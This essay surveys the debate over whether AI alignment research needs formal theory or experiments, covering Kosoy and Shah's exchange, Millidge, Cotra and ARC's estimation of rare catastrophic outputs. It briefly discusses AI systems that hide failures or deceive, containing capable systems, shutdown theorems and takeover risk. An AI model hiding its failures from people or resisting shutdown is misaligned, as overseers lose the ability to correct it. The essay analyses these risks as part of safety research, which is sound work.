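Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, told Rohin Shah that experiments are important but can't be sufficient. She argued that without a theory, nobody knows what an experiment lets them safely infer about a system they haven't tested. Shah answered that he solves new programming problems all the time without a mathematical theory of how to write code.

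Shah took the joke seriously and replied that the ingredients had presumably been arranged slightly differently from any she had seen before, so she had extrapolated successfully. He saw no difference in kind between that and informal arguments about AI risk, and asked why she trusted one and not the other.

Kosoy argued in a reply essay that human intuition developed for tasks like making a sandwich. Making a sandwich resembles things people have done throughout their history and involves few steps, so one could teach it to a person from almost any culture. AI risk takes years of study even to understand, and she sees little reason to trust intuition on a problem so far from the tasks it developed for.

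Kosoy argues that mathematics helps because other people can check an argument and build on it without sharing its author's intuitions. The author can examine it too, and may find that a belief came from bias. Mathematical language also gives people a better sense of which explanations are simple. For thousands of years they explained natural events as the acts of humanlike beings, because such stories come easily to a human brain. And mathematics can produce precise quantities where intuition gives only a rough idea. A mathematician objected in a comment on the essay that research mathematics is itself full of fuzzy intuition. Kosoy agreed, but replied that people agree far more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is.

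#### The bridge

Kosoy and Shah also argued about bridges that collapse through resonance. Suppose a steady push bends a bridge by one centimetre. If the same push comes and goes in time with the bridge's natural swing, the swing builds up. In the standard model of a vibrating object, it reaches 1/(2*ζ*) times the steady bend, where *ζ* measures how strongly friction damps the motion. With *ζ* = 0.01, the bridge swings by 50 centimetres. An engineer who extrapolated from tests with only steady loads would underestimate the swing by a factor of 50.

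Shah used the example of a bridge that collapses from resonance to argue against proofs. An engineer who had never heard of resonance could not have proved such a bridge safe, because it was unsafe. She would have either failed to prove anything or relied on unrealistic assumptions. He expects the same two outcomes in most problems that involve a complicated real environment. Kosoy replied that resonance appears in even the simplest model of a swinging object, and that a proof that the bridge withstands every force within a certain range of sizes and frequencies would rule out collapse by resonance, even if the engineer had never thought of it.

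The two sides are imagining engineers who make different assumptions about the loads on a bridge. If the engineer assumes that all loads are steady, she can prove the bridge safe, but it falls down. If she assumes only that no push exceeds a certain strength, she can't complete the proof, and finding out why will lead her to resonance. A theorem can protect people from a danger they haven't thought of only if its assumptions allow for that danger, and the off-switch theorem's assumptions ruled out Carey's sign error.

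Kosoy accepts that assumptions about the physical world are often false. When the stakes justify the effort, she would calculate how much violating each assumption would change the result, then find out by other means whether the real violations are small enough to tolerate.

#### Shah's two machines

Shah doubts that people will have time for this. To defend a less ambitious research target, he imagined that someone will flip a fair coin 21 times and you have to say whether there were more heads or tails. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never errs, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Shah said A is much the better plan, though he didn't give the figures. A would be right about 97% of the time, and B 75% if you guess whenever it isn't ready.

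A's advantage is large, and it lasts until A misreports more than about 15% of flips. But choosing A on this basis requires knowing roughly how often it will err in use. If the 1% figure comes from tests on easier coins, the argument for A relies on the kind of extrapolation that Kosoy questions. A theorem showing only that the error rate stays below 15% on unfamiliar coins would be narrow, but it would be enough to justify choosing A.

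Kosoy conceded that under time pressure the best approach may be to combine unrealistic models, data and informal reasoning. She did not see why people should settle for that so early, since trying to build a realistic model would probably produce insights even if it failed. She later judged that none of the main participants in the wider debate had changed their views much.

### How many attempts people will get

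Kosoy illustrated her remark about extrapolation with spaceflight. Engineers can't rely on trial and error to send a spaceship to Mars because the consequences of each error are too serious, and she thinks the same is true of building a superintelligent AI. If there may be no second chance after a serious failure, people need grounds for confidence before they switch the system on. A theorem can provide some because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including systems larger than any tested. Altair points out that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try, and that cosmologists built a precise theory of the early universe, which they could not intervene in.

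These examples support theory more than working without data. Cosmologists can still observe the universe even though they can't rerun it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has argued for more empirical work, notes that theory and experiment were closely linked in early twentieth-century physics, which is how physicists worked out most of the theory before building a nuclear weapon.

In a forum discussion of safety theorems, one participant rejected the way theorists frame the problem. They argued that however many guarantees someone proves, reality will do something the proof left out. They wanted MIRI to give up the doctrine that people must get alignment right the first time, and to look for ways to iterate. Another participant questioned whether high confidence requires a proof. This participant said they would happily switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture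 is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the evidence for it is very strong.

Millidge suggests two ways to get more attempts. Researchers could deliberately produce deception and other failures in models too weak to be dangerous, and learn to measure them. They could also try to confine a more capable system for long enough to study it. If researchers can learn nothing about strong systems from weak ones, and nobody can contain a strong one for a reasonable time, he shares Yudkowsky's pessimism. The remaining hope would then be to work out a general theory from whatever evidence exists and apply it in a single attempt.

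To compare these positions using invented figures, suppose a safety plan works with probability 0.6, and a theorem would raise that to 0.7. Suppose also that attempts are independent, and that people survive and notice every failure.

| Number of attempts | Chance of success without the theorem | Chance with the theorem | Gain from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 2 | 84% | 91% | 7 points |
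| 3 | 93.6% | 97.3% | 3.7 points |

The theorem is worth most when there is only one attempt, as its defenders say. But if people could recover from every failure, a second attempt would add 24 points, more than twice what the theorem adds. A second attempt helps less if some failures are fatal or go unnoticed. If people can recover from only a quarter of failures, it adds 6 points, which is less than the theorem adds. The two add the same amount when people can recover from about 42% of failures. A system that hides its failures until it is too late to correct them would greatly reduce the share people can recover from, which is why deception matters so much to both sides.

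Researchers who want to improve AI systems by trial and error have reason to care about theorems on stopping a system and detecting its errors. "The Off-Switch Game" gives conditions under which a robot will let people switch it off, and people who can stop a faulty system can usually try again. The theorems on debate are about whether a judge can detect a wrong answer.

A theorem also has to be available before developers try to build the system it applies to, and they may not wait for it. A participant in the same discussion compared two blockchain platforms. Ethereum grew quickly but had security failures that lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of its former developers started Cardano, which was designed to suit formal verification, and it hasn't overtaken Ethereum. The participant acknowledged that Ethereum may have won simply by being first. Still, the case suggests that people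 who need a product soon may not choose the one with the better proofs.

### What counts as feedback on an idea

In 2025, Altair described his working day as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next, and being asked which ones he plans feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. He writes in *Agent foundations* that existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He thinks the field lacks an understanding of information it already has.

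The anonymous critic, who does not work in AI safety, argues that for every simple mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are a great many similar-looking ones that don't, and that a theorist can find out which kind she has only by testing it against reality. A theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to learn that her model is wrong, and may keep proving correct theorems about it indefinitely.

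The critic also disagreed that there is nothing to test. Humans are generally intelligent and are agents at least some of the time, and current AI models are cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI, which will probably be messy too. The critic added that the field doesn't know how far the systems people want to align behave like agents, which nobody can settle by thought alone.

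Another commenter, aysja, defended armchair reasoning by listing ideas that came from first principles, including Turing machines, Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded because scientists compared them with observations and threw out the versions that failed. That is a fair description of physics and biology, though it fits Turing machines less well. The two claims are compatible, because aysja had claimed only that thinking can produce an idea, while the critic was describing how people find out whether an idea is right.

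Altair's answer narrowed the dispute considerably. He had used "experiments" to mean things like training a network, not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He did not have one yet after more than three years of work, and would not have been surprised if it took a few more.

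After this clarification, Altair and his critic disagree mainly about how long a theorist may reasonably go without a test. A weakness in Altair's position is that a researcher on the right track and a confused one would both report that the theory isn't ready. A theorist can reduce this problem by saying in advance what result would count against an assumption, even if the theory is unfinished.

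One commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have no practical way of testing, and asked for predictions. Cole Wyeth offered one, having predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences from the distribution behind Solomonoff induction, in which the outputs of short programs are the most likely. The models apparently can do this. Wyeth called the connection with theory very loose and is working on a better example. Still, the prediction could have failed, and testing it required only an existing language model.

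#### Millidge on the history of science

Millidge argues from the history of science that a field without new evidence splits into schools that disagree about fundamentals. Their members refine arguments against each other for decades without settling anything, even if they are highly intelligent. His reason is partly statistical, since each stage of an argument has many possible next steps and each step has some chance of being wrong. If each step is 95% reliable, a chain of twenty has only a 36% chance of being right throughout.

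A formal proof removes almost all error from the steps of an argument, however many there are, but it doesn't make the premises more likely to be true. If the argument needs five independent assumptions about the world, each 80% likely to be true, there is only a 33% chance that all of them are. Formal work therefore helps most in long arguments from a few well-supported premises. Arguments about agents and training are often short, and rest on premises that nobody has tested.

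Millidge's main historical example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built one in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in 1764, but the theory of why such engines work began only with Sadi Carnot in the early nineteenth century. Millidge doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks a fifty-year gap between the first superintelligent systems and a theory of them would probably be fatal. He also thinks theory supplies the generality that methods need to work on more capable systems. He wants a constant exchange between theory and experiment.

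Another of Millidge's examples arguably helps Altair. Anyone could have deduced the theory of evolution from facts known for thousands of years, such as that children resemble their parents and that some organisms have more offspring than others. Millidge takes the long delay as evidence that people are bad at drawing new conclusions from what they already know. But it also shows that people can have much of the information they need and still lack understanding, which Altair believes is the case with agency. Even so, Charles Darwin relied on observation as well as reasoning.

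### Cotra's view and the variety within each camp

Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI risk, said in 2022 that she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, measured both by hours spent and by credit deserved. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen, and rated work like logical induction far below the earlier arguments that had established the problem, such as the orthogonality thesis. If two researchers shared her view of the problem, she would usually be more excited about the one running experiments.

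She also thought a lot of empirical safety work was less useful than it could be, partly because the people doing it did not share her view of the problem and concentrated on less central difficulties. One participant in the discussion was much harsher, and thought that, apart from research on making models more transparent, five years of empirical alignment work had made AI more capable and brought almost no progress on alignment.

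Cotra also thought that readers judge empirical papers by the wrong standard. In her view, a paper on training models to criticise each other's answers may not change anyone's understanding of the problem, but its value lies in the skills and tools that a laboratory gains and will need later. If she is right, such a paper can be useful even if a theorist learns nothing from it. The same reasoning applies to theorems, which may clear up a confusion even if engineers can't use them.

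The main exception to her scepticism about theory was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on mathematical methods for understanding neural networks. She said she had a massive conflict of interest because her husband founded it, and that she would sympathise with anyone who was as sceptical of ARC's work as she was of other theory.

### ARC's attempt to beat random sampling

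A developer may want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes takes too many runs if they are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which describes the group's progress in 2025, gives an example in which knowing a system's structure helps. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds one time in a million. If someone can tell from the system's internals that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while estimating the probability of a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10^18.

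Trained networks have far more complicated structure than this, and ARC does not expect people to understand it. Its researchers want an algorithm that can take a formal explanation of a network, perhaps as long as the network itself, and calculate the estimate from it. Their guiding conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that for any kind of network there is a *mechanistic* method that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, estimates its average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses it to mean that the method deduces the answer from the structure instead of generalising from random trials.

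The first version of the principle was flawed because the "explanation" could state the answer. ARC now requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. With an informal goal such as "explain the network", this problem would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how ARC moved from experiments to theory. In its earlier work on rare outputs, methods that used a model's internals had beaten naive sampling. ARC then turned to theory about simpler networks. By the end of 2025, it had a method that was competitive with sampling on some problems about random geometric and logical conditions, a proof sketch for networks with random weights, and partial progress on a two-layer network with a trained second layer.

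#### The 2026 theorem

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the finished result for random weights. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function, in this case replacing negative results with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs to within an error of about *ε*. If each layer has *n* units, sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs of about *n*² operations each, or *n*²/*ε*² operations in total. ARC's algorithm needs about *n*/*ε*². For a network 1,000 units wide, that is a thousand times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors.

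The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the units' averages, variances and some of their more complicated correlations, without ever running the network. ARC published the basic method in 2022, but its researchers found the details that make it accurate only after they made beating sampling their goal.

The theorem holds for networks of fixed depth once they are wide enough, but it gives no guarantee at any particular width. ARC therefore tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. Its best versions beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as *N* samples would take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities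 a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* with a relative error under 30%.

The algorithm often did worse than sampling when compared on actual running time, because nobody had seriously optimised it for real hardware. More importantly, the result covers networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and so can't deceive anyone. The algorithm currently ignores complicated correlations, some of which training can make much more important. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which would follow a network through training, to be much harder. The 2026 theorem does not show that developers can detect a model that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly elsewhere, though they might be able to if the inductive step succeeds.

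ARC nevertheless has a way to test its methods, which Altair's critic found missing in agent foundations. Anyone can compare a method's estimate with the result of sampling, and a bad method will do worse. ARC says it previously had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. The post's author reports faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since first joining as an intern in 2022, and mostly credits the more specific goal.

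*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to design better algorithms for the same kind of network and offers at least $100,000 in prizes. One entrant reported that language models had done almost all the research and experimentation for their submission, including a list of 69 rejected ideas. This was possible because the contest has a clear numerical score. A similar contest for finding the right definition of an agent would be hard to set up. Other researchers have also taken up ARC's more theoretical questions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of random networks for studying an ARC conjecture about the limits of interpretability.

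ARC's approach works because experimenters can measure the quantity in the theorem, an average output. It doesn't carry over to every theorem. Logical induction has no such quantity, since its main guarantees are about the distant future. But a theorist choosing between two formulations of a problem can often prefer the one that somebody could check on a real system.

### What each premise implies for a theorem

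| Premise | Usual agent-foundations view | Usual empirical view | What it implies for a narrow theorem | Evidence that would move people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency has a compact theory | Agents share general principles, as computers do | Intelligence is messy, as fitness and societies are | A component of a general theory is useful only if that theory exists. A theorem about one training method doesn't depend on it. | One set of concepts that predicts the behaviour of both people and trained networks, or repeated failure to find one |
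| Experiments don't extrapolate without theory | Only a theory shows what a test implies for an untested system | Informal reasoning extrapolates well enough in most engineering | It is worth most if its assumptions still hold for systems that nobody has tested | Whether safety methods that work on small models keep working on much larger ones |
| People will get few attempts | The first serious failure may be the last | People can make failures visible and survivable | It is worth more the fewer failures people can recover from. Theorems about shutdown and oversight help on either view. | Whether failures produced in weak models resemble those of stronger ones, and whether people can contain the stronger ones |
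| Theorists can progress without experiments | Thinking and proof are enough until there is a theory to test | Without tests, a theorist can't discover that the model is wrong | It is more convincing if its author names a measurement that could count against it | A surprising prediction from theory that experiments confirm, or many more years without one |
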